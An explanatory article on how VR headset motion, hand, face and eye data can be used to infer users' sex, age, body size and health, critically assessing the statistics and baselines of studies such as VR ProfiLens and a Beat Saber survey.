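# Inferring emotion, health and demographics from VR sensor data

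## What a VR headset measures and who receives the data

A virtual reality (VR) headset is a display worn over the eyes. It shows a three-dimensional scene that seems to stay still while the wearer looks around. To do this, the headset must measure the head's position and direction many times a second and redraw the picture to match. It must also track the hands, because people in VR pick things up, press buttons and swing swords. In shared worlds, other people see the wearer as an animated figure, called an avatar, which is convincing only if it moves as the wearer does. Some headsets also track the fingers and mouth so that the avatar can copy them.

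A VR headset is useless if it can't follow the wearer's head, so tracking isn't optional in the way location access often is on a phone. But the same measurements also contain information about the wearer. The headset's height above the floor gives a fair idea of how tall a standing wearer is, and researchers have also tried to infer sex, age, mood, anxiety and illness. Guessing a fact about a person that the person did not state is called attribute inference, or profiling.

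### What an app receives

Many VR apps read the headset's sensors through OpenXR, an open standard that gives developers one interface for headsets from different makers. *VR ProfiLens* (Jarin, Figueira and colleagues, 2026), a study of what consumer apps could learn about their users, sorts the signals available through OpenXR into four sensor groups: body motion, hand joints, facial expression and eye gaze.

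Body motion data is the oldest and most common of these. It records the position and rotation of the headset and the two hand-held controllers over time. Headsets typically take these readings between 60 and 144 times a second, according to *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Rack and colleagues, 2023). A position takes three numbers and the OpenXR standard writes a rotation as four, so each reading holds 21 numbers for the three objects. At 90 readings a second, that is nearly 1,900 numbers a second. Jarin and colleagues also recorded how fast each controller moved and turned, which adds another 12 numbers per reading.

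Many headsets can track the wearer's bare hands with cameras when the controllers are put down. The OpenXR standard, published by an industry consortium called the Khronos Group, defines 26 tracked points per hand. HTC Vive, a headset maker, lists them for developers as four on the thumb, five on each of the other fingers, and one each for the wrist and palm. Each point has its own position and rotation, so hand-joint data is much bulkier than body motion data, although it describes a smaller part of the body.

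Facial expression data is a list of numbers called blendshape weights. Each one gives the strength of a particular face movement at that moment, such as a raised eyebrow, a wrinkled nose or a dropped jaw. Meta's *Face Tracking in Movement SDK for OpenXR*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a smile, which may combine a pull at both corners of the lips with a movement of the cheeks and a slight closing of the eyes. The movements come from the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue that psychologists use to describe faces. Each entry, called an action unit, stands for one visible muscle movement.

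| Sensor group | What one reading contains | Numbers per reading |
|---|---|---|
| Body motion | Position and rotation of the headset and two controllers | 21, or 33 with controller velocities |
| Hand joints | Position and rotation of 26 points on each hand | 364 |
| Facial expression | One weight per face movement | 64 in *VR ProfiLens*; 70 in Meta's current interface |
| Eye gaze | Position and rotation of each eye | 14 |

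The number of facial measurements varies because makers have not agreed on one list. Hand tracking has a ratified extension of the standard, the Khronos Group's *XR_EXT_hand_tracking*, but each vendor has its own extension for face tracking. The Khronos Group registry lists 52 weights for ByteDance's extension and 37 for the lips alone in HTC's. Jarin and colleagues used an older Meta extension and report 64 facial elements, which they map to 31 action units, though their key to the elements runs only from 1 to 63. Meta has since deprecated that extension in favour of one that also covers the tongue.

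Sampling rates for hands and faces are harder to determine than those for body motion. WorldViz, which sells VR software to researchers, lists up to 90 readings a second for both on the Quest Pro, a Meta headset with a full set of sensors that several of these studies use. These may not all be new measurements, because an app requests the facial expression at a particular time and Meta's software returns the nearest value it can supply, using modelling to fill any gaps.

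### From camera images to a list of numbers

An app that reads facial expression data this way receives abstracted sensor data, which are numbers that the headset computes from its camera images and other raw readings. The app does not receive the images or raw readings themselves. The data structure that the Khronos Group publishes for Meta's older extension has fields for the weights, the tracking confidence, a status and a time, but no field for an image.

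*REFA* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a face-tracking system built at Meta's Reality Labs. The headset contains five infrared cameras. Two are aimed at the eyes and eyebrows, two at the mouth and one at the area between the eyebrows. Each takes a 400 by 400 pixel picture 30 times a second. A neural network small enough to run on the headset shrinks each picture and reduces it to 512 numbers that summarise its visual features. From these summaries it estimates 53 weights for facial movements, ranging from 0 when a movement is absent to 1 when it is as strong as a person can make it. Another eight weights describe how the face follows the direction of the eyes. In total, the system reduces 800,000 pixels to 61 numbers 30 times a second.

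The weights contain no skin colour, wrinkles or beard. This is partly deliberate, because a developer can then apply the same weights to an avatar of any appearance, human or otherwise. Zhang and colleagues also added facial hair and glasses to their synthetic training images so that the network could handle them. The weights must preserve movement, so that the avatar smiles when its owner smiles. The designers took particular care over less common movements. They gave each eye its own branch of the network to detect winks, because people's eyes usually open and close together and a simple network would learn to predict that they always do.

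This is why abstraction gives only partial privacy. It removes the photograph, which would let a stranger recognise the wearer, but keeps the timing, strength and asymmetry of the expressions. Meta tells developers that they can read the weights directly to find out whether a person is blinking or smiling. Body motion data is similarly reduced from sensor readings to coordinates, but because coordinates have a scale, they preserve some anatomy as well as behaviour, so a tall person's headset is still recorded as higher up.

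Psychologists knew in the 1970s that movement alone could reveal information about a person. Nair and colleagues trace the idea to a 1977 study by James Cutting and Lynn Kozlowski, who taped reflective material to eight places on the bodies of six people and filmed them moving. They turned up the contrast on a television monitor until only moving points of light were visible. Viewers then guessed each person's sex from the points and were right up to 63% of the time, which was not much better than chance but was statistically significant. Nair and colleagues also cite a 2005 study that reached 79% accuracy for sex and a 2016 study that reached 66% accuracy in distinguishing children from adults.

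These laboratory studies are a precedent for VR, but they do not prove that the same inferences work there. Their subjects wore eight or more markers, often on parts of the body that a basic headset does not track. A headset with two controllers tracks only three objects, usually all above the waist. Whether three are enough was not tested at any scale until the 2020s.

### Who can see the data

Abstraction determines what data leaves the headset, and where it goes next depends on the app. Nair and colleagues describe this flow in four steps, taken from a survey of VR privacy by Gonzalo Munilla Garrido, Vivek Nair and Dawn Song. The data starts at the device, where the app uses it to draw the scene. A multiplayer app also sends the motion data to a server, which sends it to the other users, whose headsets need it to draw the first user's avatar. The device, the app, the server and the other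 users could each try to make inferences from the data they receive.

The parties that receive headset data don't all have the same access to it. The headset's maker controls the cameras and the software that reads them, so it can access the raw images and the motion data before anything has degraded it. Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of research on motion privacy, that the maker is also the easiest party to hold to account because it is an identifiable company with a reputation and a legal department. An app's developer gets abstracted data from the sensor groups the app can access, which depends partly on the wearer's permission. According to Jarin and colleagues, outside companies whose code runs within an app, such as analytics providers, may have the same access as the developer.

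A server receives the data the app forwards, which may be compressed. Other users generally receive the least, but they still see a moving body. Another user could also film an avatar from their own screen, and the wearer would have no way of knowing. Ibragimov and colleagues describe how that user could recover the positions of the avatar's joints from the video, though the clip may be short or the avatar half hidden behind a wall.

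Each recipient along the route receives less data than the one before, so if other users can infer something, every earlier recipient usually can too. For this reason, Nair and colleagues chose to study what other users can infer. They used recordings from Beat Saber, a rhythm game in which the player slices flying blocks with a pair of sabers. Players can install an extension called BeatLeader that posts their scores to a public leaderboard. Each score comes with a recording of the player's head and hand movements so that anyone can check for cheating. By 2023 players had uploaded more than 4 million scores.

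The four-step flow leaves out people who get data from such archives. Ibragimov and colleagues treat people who obtain recordings afterwards, from leaderboards, app logs or research datasets, as a separate kind of adversary who needs no access to the headset, the app or the game session. One public dataset holds recordings from 105,000 users.

### Which headsets track faces and hands

How much any of these parties can learn depends first on the hardware. Many current headsets, including Meta's Quest 3 and Apple's Vision Pro, can track bare hands, but camera-based face tracking is uncommon. Among Meta's headsets, the company's developer reference lists it only for the Quest Pro, which Meta no longer sells. The Quest 3 and the cheaper Quest 3S have no cameras pointing at the face, so they estimate its movements from the wearer's voice. This can animate a talking mouth but gives little direct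 evidence of a silent frown.

HTC's Vive Focus Vision tracks the eyes and hands itself but needs an attachment to track the lower face, according to WorldViz's *How to Connect the Vive Focus Vision Face Tracker to SightLab* (2026). Google's headset operating system, Android XR, also supports face tracking. Android Developers' *XR_ANDROID_face_tracking OpenXR extension* describes an interface that turns images from user-facing cameras into blendshape weights, on headsets that have such cameras. For the owner of a current Quest in late 2026, the realistic exposure is body motion, hand joints and a facial signal derived from speech.

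### Recognising a person and guessing a fact

Much of the publicity about VR motion data concerns identification, which means working out which known person produced a recording. Nair and colleagues cite a laboratory study that reported 95% accuracy among 511 people, and their own group's earlier work, which reported 94.3% accuracy among more than 55,000 Beat Saber players.

Those figures do not apply to attribute inference. To identify someone, a model needs an earlier recording of that person, while to guess someone's age, it needs recordings of other people whose ages are known and has to find something that people of similar age have in common. A quirk in how one player swings a saber is ideal for identifying that player but may be worthless for guessing their age. However, attribute inference can be applied to people the observer has never encountered, and the engineering is much the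 same as for identification. Ibragimov and colleagues note that a researcher can often keep the data and the learning method and train the model on sex instead of names.

The attributes also differ in how long they last. An emotional state may change within a minute, while being prone to anxiety is a lasting trait. Jarin and colleagues expected flight simulators to produce mostly fear and stress, and they separately asked each participant about fear of heights. A model that detects alarm during a simulated dive is detecting an emotional state rather than a phobia, since many people without a phobia would also be alarmed.

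The literature does not always separate passing states from health attributes, and stress is an example. Ibragimov and colleagues class it as a passing state, with emotion and attention. Jarin and colleagues class it under health, and used one questionnaire answer from each person to represent that person's sessions in all ten of their apps. Two papers that both report inferring stress could therefore have inferred different things.

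### How much research there is

Ibragimov and colleagues give the best available count of papers on motion privacy in VR and related technologies. They searched the main databases in May 2026, followed up citations, and ended with 134 papers, 100 of which had appeared since August 2022. Sixty-two of the 134 are attack papers, which propose or test ways of extracting private information from motion.

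Most of the attack papers in the review are about identifying users. There are 49 of these, compared with 8 on demographics, 8 on health and physiology, 7 on cognitive and affective states, and 3 on behaviour, intentions and preferences. Some papers fall into more than one category. Head movement was used in 40 papers, hand movement in 28 and eye data in 28. The count for hand movement includes controllers, so it overstates how much is known about bare hands.

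Only one of the 62 used facial motion. *BehaVR* (2023), an earlier paper by Jarin and others, combined it with eye, head and hand data to identify people. The review counted no published attempts to infer a personal attribute from a headset's facial expression data. That count is slightly too low, because *VR ProfiLens*, a study with 20 participants, did this and appears to meet the review's inclusion criteria, but is missing from its references.

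## How a recording becomes a guess about a person, and how the guess is scored

To infer something about a person from headset data, researchers start with recordings of people for whom they already know the answer. They condense the recordings, train a model to link the condensed data to the answers, and test it on people whose data was not used in training. *VR ProfiLens* is a useful example of these steps because it covers all four sensor groups and shows most of the difficulties of scoring such guesses.

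### Recordings and labels

Jarin and colleagues recruited 20 people aged 20 to 40. Each wore a Quest Pro and used ten popular apps, including two social worlds, two flight simulators, Beat Saber and an archery game. Participants used each app first with the controllers and then with bare hands, so the body motion data and the hand-joint data were recorded at different times. Each app yielded five to six minutes of data per sensor group, or three to four hours per person across all apps. Data collection took three months.

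The recording method came from *BehaVR* (Jarin, Cui and colleagues, 2023), which had studied identification with the same 20 people. The games ran on a PC, and the headset sent its readings there over Wi-Fi through ALVR, an open-source streaming program. The researchers altered ALVR to save a copy of the readings as they arrived. They did not alter the games, and they gave only rough instructions, such as to putt a golf ball into the hole. Players chose how to do it and how many times.

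The labels, meaning the answers a model learns to reproduce, came mostly from a questionnaire. Either the lead researcher took body measurements in the laboratory or the participants supplied them. Jarin and colleagues began with 48 attributes and kept 29. They dropped physical disability because nobody reported one, and the distance between the pupils because half the participants did not supply it. Most of the remaining attributes have two possible answers, such as fit or unfit, organised or unorganised, and under 30 or not.

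A model trained on these labels can only learn what they contain, so one that learns to pick out "organised" people has learned to pick out people who describe themselves as organised. The paper acknowledges that self-reporting may introduce bias. The study also had no participants under 18, so it could not test whether a model can tell children from adults, which an age check would need to do. The group was unusually uniform in other ways too, as all 20 participants had a graduate education and gave computer science or electrical engineering as their academic field.

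### Turning a second of movement into a row of numbers

The researchers cut each recording into one-second blocks. At 90 readings a second, a block of body motion data contains 90 values for each of 33 quantities, or 2,970 numbers. For each quantity, they kept five statistics: the maximum, minimum, mean, median and standard deviation (how widely the values spread around the mean). This reduces the block to 165 numbers, called features. In the same way, the 64 facial weights become 320 features and the 364 hand-joint values become 1,820.

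The 46 eye-gaze features come from the earlier study, which found that three rotation values per eye carried information. Those six values and the three differences between the eyes make nine quantities. Five statistics for each quantity give 45 features, and the distance between the pupils is the 46th.

In this summary, the maximum captures the headset's height above the floor, and the spread of a controller's rotation shows how much the wrist turned, but the order of events is lost. Raising a hand and then lowering it gives the same position statistics as lowering it and then raising it, if the hand passes through the same places at the same pace. A slow sweep and a fast tremor can also have the same spread. The controller velocities, which earlier studies had left out, help to distinguish the sweep from the tremor, but they don't record the order of events either.

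Jarin and colleagues then trained two kinds of model on the features, random forests and LightGBM, both built from decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the headset rose above 1.6 metres and, if so, whether the left hand moved quickly. Each path through the tests ends in an answer. A random forest trains many trees on different random portions of the data and combines their answers by vote. LightGBM trains its trees one after another, each to correct errors left by the trees before it.

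For height, weight and other measurements, the researchers used a version of the random forest that outputs a number. They counted a guess as correct if it was close enough, for example within 5 centimetres for height or 5 pounds for weight. They also report these results as F1 scores, although F1 is a measure for categories, and they do not explain the conversion. Hand length is on their list of 29 selected attributes, but their results tables have reaction time in its place, and they do not describe how they measured reaction time.

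### Reading the motion frame by frame

A sequence model keeps the order of the measurements, which the five statistics discard. In their Beat Saber study, Nair and colleagues used the first 1,024 frames of each recording, or 7 to 17 seconds of play, depending on the headset's sampling rate. Each frame had 21 position and rotation values, and they fed all 21,504 values to a transformer, the type of neural network also used in chatbots.

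Their transformer first converts the 21 values of each frame into 24 new ones and adds a signal that marks the frame's place in the sequence. It then recalculates each frame as a weighted mixture of all the frames, with weights learned during training. This lets it relate the start of a swing to its end, or one swing to another several seconds later. A final layer reduces the result to a single number that the model uses to choose between two answers, such as "old" and "young".

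Nair and colleagues also tried random forests, and found that transformers did better on most attributes. In *BehaVR*, however, tree-based models did better than a long short-term memory network, an older kind of sequence model. The tasks were different, so these results do not show which approach is better in general. One likely reason for the difference is the amount of data. A sequence model has to learn from the data which patterns matter, and Nair and colleagues could train each of theirs on 20,000 Beat Saber recordings, while *BehaVR* had only 20 people.

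Tree-based models are also easier to inspect. Jarin and colleagues could rank their features, and the maximum height of the headset was among the most important for several attributes, including gender and physical fitness. Nair and colleagues could not easily determine what their transformers had used. They suggest that some of their results may be indirect. For example, a model might infer that someone is married from its estimate of the person's age.

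### Why the test needs new people

In *BehaVR*, features like these identified the 20 participants with up to 100% accuracy in many apps, which is a problem for testing attribute inference. If the researchers had shuffled all the one-second blocks, trained a model on most of them and tested it on the rest, every person would have appeared in both sets. The model could have identified each participant and repeated the answer attached to that person's training blocks. It would then have scored well on any question, even if the researchers had assigned the answers at random.

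A user-disjoint test prevents this by keeping each person's data entirely in training or entirely in testing. Jarin and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation with this restriction. With 20 people, that means dividing them into five groups of four, training on 16 people and testing on the other four, then repeating until each group has been tested once. The published score is the average over the five rounds.

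The Beat Saber researchers also kept people separate, and they gave each answer the same number of people and the same number of recordings. *VR ProfiLens* did not have enough participants to do that, so its results depend heavily on how the scoring handles some answers having more participants than others.

### Precision, recall and F1

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of all guesses that are right. It can flatter a model when one answer is much more common than the other, which is why many researchers prefer F1. To calculate F1, they first pick one answer as the "positive" one. Precision is the share of positive guesses that are right, and recall is the share of true positives that the model finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

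F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A model with perfect precision that finds only a tenth of the true cases has an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of only 0.18. Papers often give F1 as a percentage. *VR ProfiLens*, by Jarin and colleagues, reports an F1 of up to about 90% in its abstract.

For example, 16 of the 20 participants described themselves as "organised" and four did not. If a model labelled 15 people organised and was right about 14 of them, its precision would be 14 out of 15, or 0.93, its recall would be 14 out of 16, or 0.88, and its F1 would be 0.90. It would also correctly identify three of the four unorganised people, which would be impressive.

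A program with no sensor data that labels everybody organised would have a precision of 16 out of 20, or 0.80, and a recall of 1.00, because it never misses an organised person. Its F1 would be 0.89.

F1 barely distinguishes the two because it gives no direct credit for recognising the negative cases. When the positive answer is the common one, the rare people whom it is hard to spot hardly affect the score. In general, if a share p of the group holds the common answer, always guessing that answer has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so:

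F1 = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

The constant-guess baseline is 0.67 when the group is evenly split and 0.89 when the split is 80 to 20. A model has to beat this baseline before its score is evidence that the sensors reveal anything.

### Two results against the baseline

Jarin and colleagues report F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.95 for predicting "organised" from body motion data, depending on the type of app. If those scores treat "organised" as the positive answer, only three of the seven are above the 0.89 that always guessing "organised" would score. The lowest, 0.70, is for a game in which players move around like gorillas.

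The results for stress are similar. Of the 20 participants, 13 reported stress, 4 denied it and 3 did not answer. Among the 17 who answered, always guessing stress would score 0.87. The reported scores from body motion range from 0.81 to 0.90. Three are slightly above that baseline, one matches it after rounding and three are below it.

These comparisons depend on how the authors calculated F1. They could have scored only the common answer, as above, or calculated a separate F1 for each answer and averaged the two. A macro average counts both answers equally, while a weighted average counts each in proportion to the number of people who gave it. A constant guess is never right about people with the rare answer, so its F1 for that answer is zero by the usual convention. For an 80/20 split, the macro average of 0.89 and 0 is 0.44, and the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.89, or 0.71.

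| Attribute and split | Constant guess, F1 of common answer | Constant guess, weighted F1 | Constant guess, macro F1 | Reported F1 from body motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organised, 16 to 4 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.70 to 0.95 |
| Stress, 13 to 4 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.81 to 0.90 |
| Sex, 11 to 9 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.65 to 0.94 |

So an F1 score of 0.81 for stress is either a little worse than guessing or nearly double the baseline, depending on which version of F1 Jarin and colleagues used. They don't specify the version in the paper or in the overview they published with their code. The overview lists the project's three components, including the "attack module" for profiling users, but doesn't describe the scoring.

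The eye gaze results hint that the F1 scores are macro averages. Eye gaze was the least informative sensor group, with F1 scores for "organised" between 0.48 and 0.66. A model with little useful information, trained on a group in which 80% are organised, would be expected to call most people organised. It would then score near 0.89 on the common answer, or near 0.71 with a weighted average. Scores around 0.5 are closer to what macro averaging would give. The same pattern could arise if the authors gave the rare answer extra weight in training, but they don't mention doing so. If they did use macro averages, every body motion score for stress and "organised" is well above the baseline, and the results are much better than the calculation for the common answer suggests.

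Averaging over the five test rounds also complicates the score. Only four people called themselves unorganised, so at least one of the five test groups contained none of them, and F1 for that answer could not be calculated in that round. Depending on its settings, the software can count the missing F1 as zero, count it as one or leave it out of the average, which can noticeably change the overall score. The same problem affects the stress question, where only four people said they were not stressed.

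### Thousands of blocks from 20 people

Jarin and colleagues score each one-second block separately, and argue that they can do this with a small group because each person contributes many samples. Five minutes in each of ten apps gives 3,000 blocks per person for each sensor group, or 60,000 across all 20 people. If those were 60,000 independent tests and a model got 90% of them right, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result) would run from about 89.8% to 90.2%.

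But blocks from the same person are not independent. Someone who moves like an anxious person without being anxious will probably do so throughout the session. If a model classifies 18 people correctly in nearly all of their blocks and two people incorrectly in nearly all of theirs, its score per block is about 90%, but it has been shown to work for only 18 of 20 people. The 95% interval for that result runs from roughly 68% to 99%. The lower limit is 68% because a model with that true success rate would get 18 or more of 20 people right about once in 40 attempts, the usual cut-off for each end of a 95% interval.

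Statisticians have a standard formula for this situation. If there are N blocks in total, m blocks per person, and a correlation of r between the errors in two blocks from the same person, the effective number of independent tests is:

N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 60,000 blocks, 3,000 from each of 20 people, and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of blocks is 40. With a correlation of 1 it is 20, and even with a weak correlation of 0.1 it is only about 200. Recording these 20 people for longer gives a better estimate of how the model performs on them, but does little to show how it would perform on someone new.

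The Beat Saber study shows how much this can matter, because Nair and colleagues counted their results both ways. Their model for physical fitness was right for 54.2% of 12,000 recordings. That looks decisive, since guessing would do as well less than one time in a thousand. When they combined each person's recordings into one guess, the model was right in 55% of 120 tests, and guessing would do as well about 16% of the time. The accuracy was almost the same, but with so few tests it was much weaker evidence that the model beat guessing. Even those 120 tests weren't all of different people, since only 78 people gave usable answers about fitness and some must have been tested more than once. Of all 50 attributes, 45 were highly significant when counted per recording and 33 when counted per person.

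*VR ProfiLens* reports 203 scores for body motion alone, covering 29 attributes in seven types of app, and gives no confidence intervals. With so many scores, some will be high by luck. A model that guessed by coin toss for each of 20 people would get at least 15 right about 2% of the time, so about four in 203 such attempts would be expected to reach at least 75% accuracy. A figure described as "up to" some percentage is therefore weaker evidence than a result that stays high across many apps.

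The problem is worst for the rare answers. Even if a model correctly recognised all four unorganised people, the 95% interval for its success rate with unorganised people in general would run from 40% to 100%. Testing on people left out of training does not remove this uncertainty, because a chance pattern can hold across the whole sample. If all four unorganised participants happened to be among the shorter ten, a model trained on three of them might link shortness with being unorganised, and would then be right about the fourth. The chance that four people picked at random all fall in the same half of the group is about 9% for any single characteristic, and about 60% for at least one of ten unrelated characteristics. The models were given between 46 and 1,820 features.

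*VR ProfiLens* had 20 participants, and the authors say this may limit how far the results generalise. They explain that it was hard to find people willing to spend hours playing ten apps and then complete a survey. Small samples are typical of laboratory work in this field. *You Can't Hide Behind Your Headset*, which inferred age and gender from head, controller and eye data, had 35 participants in VR. *VR ProfiLens* tested more apps and sensors than such studies usually do, and it's a reasonable demonstration that a wide range of attributes deserves investigation, but its sample is too small to give a reliable accuracy figure for any one of them.

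### From an F1 score to a level of risk

Jarin and colleagues sort their F1 scores into four levels of risk: low (below 0.50), moderate (0.50 to 0.70), moderately high (0.70 to 0.80) and high or very high (above 0.80). They attribute the scheme to industry practice and to guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including its framework for managing AI risk. They cite two blog posts by companies that sell machine-learning tools and a 2017 article on an earlier NIST framework. That article can't be evidence of what the AI framework contains, because the AI framework came out in 2023.

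The bands also aren't adjusted for the baseline. If the scores are for the most common answer, any attribute on which two-thirds of people give the same answer is automatically "high risk", because always guessing that answer scores 0.80 without any sensor data. If the scores are macro averages, a constant guess scores below 0.50, and the bottom band makes much more sense.

Even with the right baseline, an F1 score doesn't measure risk, which usually depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The authors link each attribute to possible threats, such as targeted advertising or harassment, and assume that the threat is as high as the F1 score. On that scale, inferring that someone is tidy is as dangerous as inferring that they are anxious if the two F1 scores are equal.

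An F1 score also depends on how common the condition is in the group. For example, a model might be right about 85% of people who have anxiety and 85% of people who don't. In a group where 45% have anxiety, as in *VR ProfiLens*, 82% of the people it flags would have it, and its F1 would be 0.84, which is high risk. In a group of 1,000 people where 100 have anxiety, it would flag 85 of them, along with 135 people who don't have it. Its precision would fall to 39% and its F1 to 0.53, which is only moderate risk. An advertiser might not mind these errors, since showing an advert to the wrong person costs very little. But a less accurate model could do more harm to the people it wrongly flags if an employer or insurer believed it.

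## Inferring sex, age, body size and background from body motion

Height is the easiest fact to infer from body motion data because the headset sits at eye level, roughly 10 centimetres below the top of the head, and most apps receive its position relative to the floor. An app can estimate a standing player's height without machine learning by adding a constant to the highest point the headset reaches. The estimate will be wrong if the player slouches, wears thick soles or has set the floor level badly.

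Arm span is harder to infer because the distance between the hand controllers approaches it only when the player stretches both arms out sideways. Some games never prompt this movement, so the widest distance recorded in a session gives only a minimum estimate.

VR sensors don't measure sex, age, ethnicity or income directly. A model can infer them only from correlated traits, such as body size, hand speed or how far someone turns a wrist. Height alone can predict sex fairly well. Suppose that men average 176 centimetres and women 163, with a standard deviation of 7 centimetres within each sex, which is close to the figures for many Western populations. Classifying everyone above 169.5 centimetres as a man and everyone else as a woman would then be right about 82% of the time. So a model that predicts sex with 82% accuracy in a standing game may be using only height.

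### Which apps reveal body size

Jarin and colleagues ranked their features by information gain, which measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the attribute being inferred. To make the ranking readable, they merged the 165 body motion features into 17 descriptions, such as "left controller height". In social, shooting, archery and rhythm apps, maximum headset height was in the top group for sex, ethnicity and body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height). Controller span and the left-right position of the head also ranked well.

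Those last two features are less informative than they sound. "Controller span" in this study is the position of one controller along the left-right axis, and none of the 165 features measures the distance between the two hands. The left-right position of the head depends largely on where the player stands in the tracked area rather than on the player's body, but among 20 people it could correlate with sex by chance.

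The scores depend heavily on the type of app. These are the F1 scores from body motion, as percentages, with the apps in order of how well they gave away height:

| Type of app | Height | Sex | Arm length | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm (Beat Saber) | 100 | 94 | 71 | 72 |
| Shooting | 90 | 90 | 66 | 80 |
| Archery | 90 | 92 | 49 | 75 |
| Social | 80 | 85 | 75 | 75 |
| Knuckle-walking (Gorilla Tag) | 69 | 78 | 50 | 69 |
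| Object handling (office and tabletop games) | 52 | 75 | 70 | 73 |
| Flight simulation | 44 | 65 | 45 | 46 |

Jarin and colleagues attribute the lowest scores to posture. Players sit or lean forward in these apps, and in Gorilla Tag they push themselves along with their hands. A seated player's headset height is the height of the chair plus the length of the trunk, neck and head. It leaves out leg length, which accounts for much of the difference between tall and short people.

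In the object-handling apps, the F1 was still 75 for sex but only 52 for height. This suggests that the models inferred sex partly from something other than height, perhaps reach or manner of moving, although with 20 participants a gap of this size isn't strong evidence.

The posture explanation fits the weight and BMI scores less well. BMI scored highest, at 81, in the object-handling apps, where height was among the hardest things to infer. The weight scores are hard to believe because the margin was only 5 pounds (2.3 kilograms) and the participants weighed between 57 and 118 kilograms. People of the same height commonly differ by far more than that margin, and even a person who could see them would struggle to guess so closely three times out of four. The conversion to F1 is also unexplained, so the weight scores are better left out of any assessment of what a headset reveals. The conversion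 is unexplained for the height scores too, but they have a much more plausible mechanism.

### The Beat Saber survey

Nair and colleagues ran a much larger study. They surveyed 1,006 Beat Saber players about their background, health and habits, and tried to infer the answers from recordings of the same people playing the game. They reduced the answers to 50 binary attributes and trained their transformers to predict them.

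For each attribute, the researchers held back 20 people for testing and trained models on others, then repeated this with new splits and pooled the results. The figures below are based on one combined guess per test player. The two possible answers were balanced, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Attribute | Players classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Height | 86.7% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Ethnicity | 70.0% |
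| Income | 68.8% |
| Sex | 63.0% |
| Political orientation | 58.0% |

Because of the pooling, one player can count as several tests, and the models from different splits share much of their training data. The 63.0% for sex must come from at least 100 tests, since fewer complete rounds of 20 can't produce that figure. With 100 independent tests, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 53% to 72%, and repeated players would make it wider. The 58.0% for political orientation also requires at least 100 tests. Random guessing would score at least that well about 7% of the time in 100 tests, or between 1% and 2% of the time in 200.

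According to the study's summary, motion reveals more than 40 personal attributes, which fits its count per recording better than its count per player. In both counts, "significant" only means better than a coin toss, and for many purposes 58% or 63% is not much better.

Balancing the answers makes the test fair but unlike the conditions in which anyone would use the model. Over 80% of the survey's respondents were male. If the model is right about 63% of men and 63% of everyone else, it would be right 63% of the time in a population that is 80% male, while calling everybody male would be right 80% of the time. The model's guesses would still be somewhat informative, because about 30% of the people it labels as not male would be labeled correctly, compared with the 20% of the whole group who are not male. An advertiser could use that, but nobody could rely on it to learn the sex of a particular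 player.

Height and age are different, because a model that correctly classifies the height of 87% of players and the age of 78% gives an observer a fairly good idea of both from some ordinary play. However, both attributes have only two values here, so the model sorts players into a younger and an older group rather than estimating their age in years. People close to the dividing line are harder to classify than people far from it, so the same model's accuracy can vary considerably depending on how many people are close.

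### The same game, two very different results for sex

Jarin and colleagues also used Beat Saber, as the only app in their rhythm group, which allows a direct comparison:

| Attribute | Jarin and colleagues, F1, 20 people | Nair and colleagues, accuracy per player |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 100% | 86.7% |
| Sex | 94% | 63.0% |
| Age | 68% | 78.3% |
| Ethnicity | 51% | 70.0% |

The smaller study did much better on sex but worse on age and ethnicity, so a stronger method alone can't explain the differences. The choice of metric explains little of the gap for sex, because the smaller study had 11 men and 9 women, and with groups that even, an F1 of 94% and an accuracy of 94% describe almost the same performance. Jarin and colleagues also scored single seconds, while the Beat Saber survey combined many recordings of each player, which should have helped the survey.

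The small sample is a better explanation. The 20 participants ranged from 154 to 190 centimetres tall, and headset height was a top feature for sex. If a simple height rule classifies 82% of adults correctly, it will get at least 19 out of 20 people right about one time in ten. A score in the nineties could therefore occur just because the men's and women's heights in the sample happened to overlap a little less than usual. The high scores in the shooting, archery and social apps add little confirmation, because the same 20 people, with the same heights, used all of them.

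Luck can't account for the whole difference, though, so the studies must also differ in some other way. If the true accuracy were 63%, a sample of 20 would produce 19 or more correct answers only about once in 800 attempts.

The 63% accuracy for sex may be partly due to how the survey recorded it. The survey's appendix gives the two values as "male" and "other", so the second group is everyone who didn't answer "male", and its average height may be closer to the men's than an all-female group's would be. The male majority also limits the training data, since the "other" group must have fewer than about 200 people and balancing the classes means using no more men than that. It is still puzzling that transformers could infer height so well and sex so poorly from the same kind of recording, because height alone should predict sex with better than 63% accuracy among men and women in general.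 With so few people to learn from, the model for sex may not have learned to use height.

The equipment also differed. Everyone in the laboratory study used the same model of headset and the same software, supervised by the same team. The survey's players used their own headsets at home, where a badly set floor height or a different controller grip adds noise. Differences in hardware could also improve a model's accuracy for reasons unrelated to how people move. The transformers read a fixed number of frames, and the hands move further between frames on a headset with a lower frame rate. If richer players tend to own headsets with higher frame rates, a model could infer some of their income from the frame rate.

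The players also differ. Those who install an extension to post their scores on a leaderboard are likely to be keen, and Beat Saber rewards everyone for making the same efficient cuts at the same moments. Nine of the 20 laboratory participants had no experience of VR until the researchers trained them. Beginners may show more of their own habits, but their motion also reveals their inexperience. Jarin and colleagues inferred from body motion in Beat Saber whether someone had used VR before, with an F1 score of 77%. If more of the men than the women had played before, a model could have classified participants as women because they moved like novices.

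For experienced players using their own equipment, 63% is the better estimate. A 94% result is possible when heights are recorded cleanly and the group happens to divide clearly by height. Neither figure applies directly to ordinary adults in a standing app, where height alone would probably give about 80%.

For age, the gap is reversed, probably because of who took part. The laboratory participants were between 20 and 40, with a median age of 26, and the researchers divided them at 30, so many must have been within a few years of the dividing line. The paper's age shares also add up to 110%, with 65% under 30, 35% aged 30 or over and another 10% who did not answer. For ethnicity, Jarin and colleagues divided participants into Asian and other because of who volunteered, so their score is little evidence of how well a model would separate any other groups.

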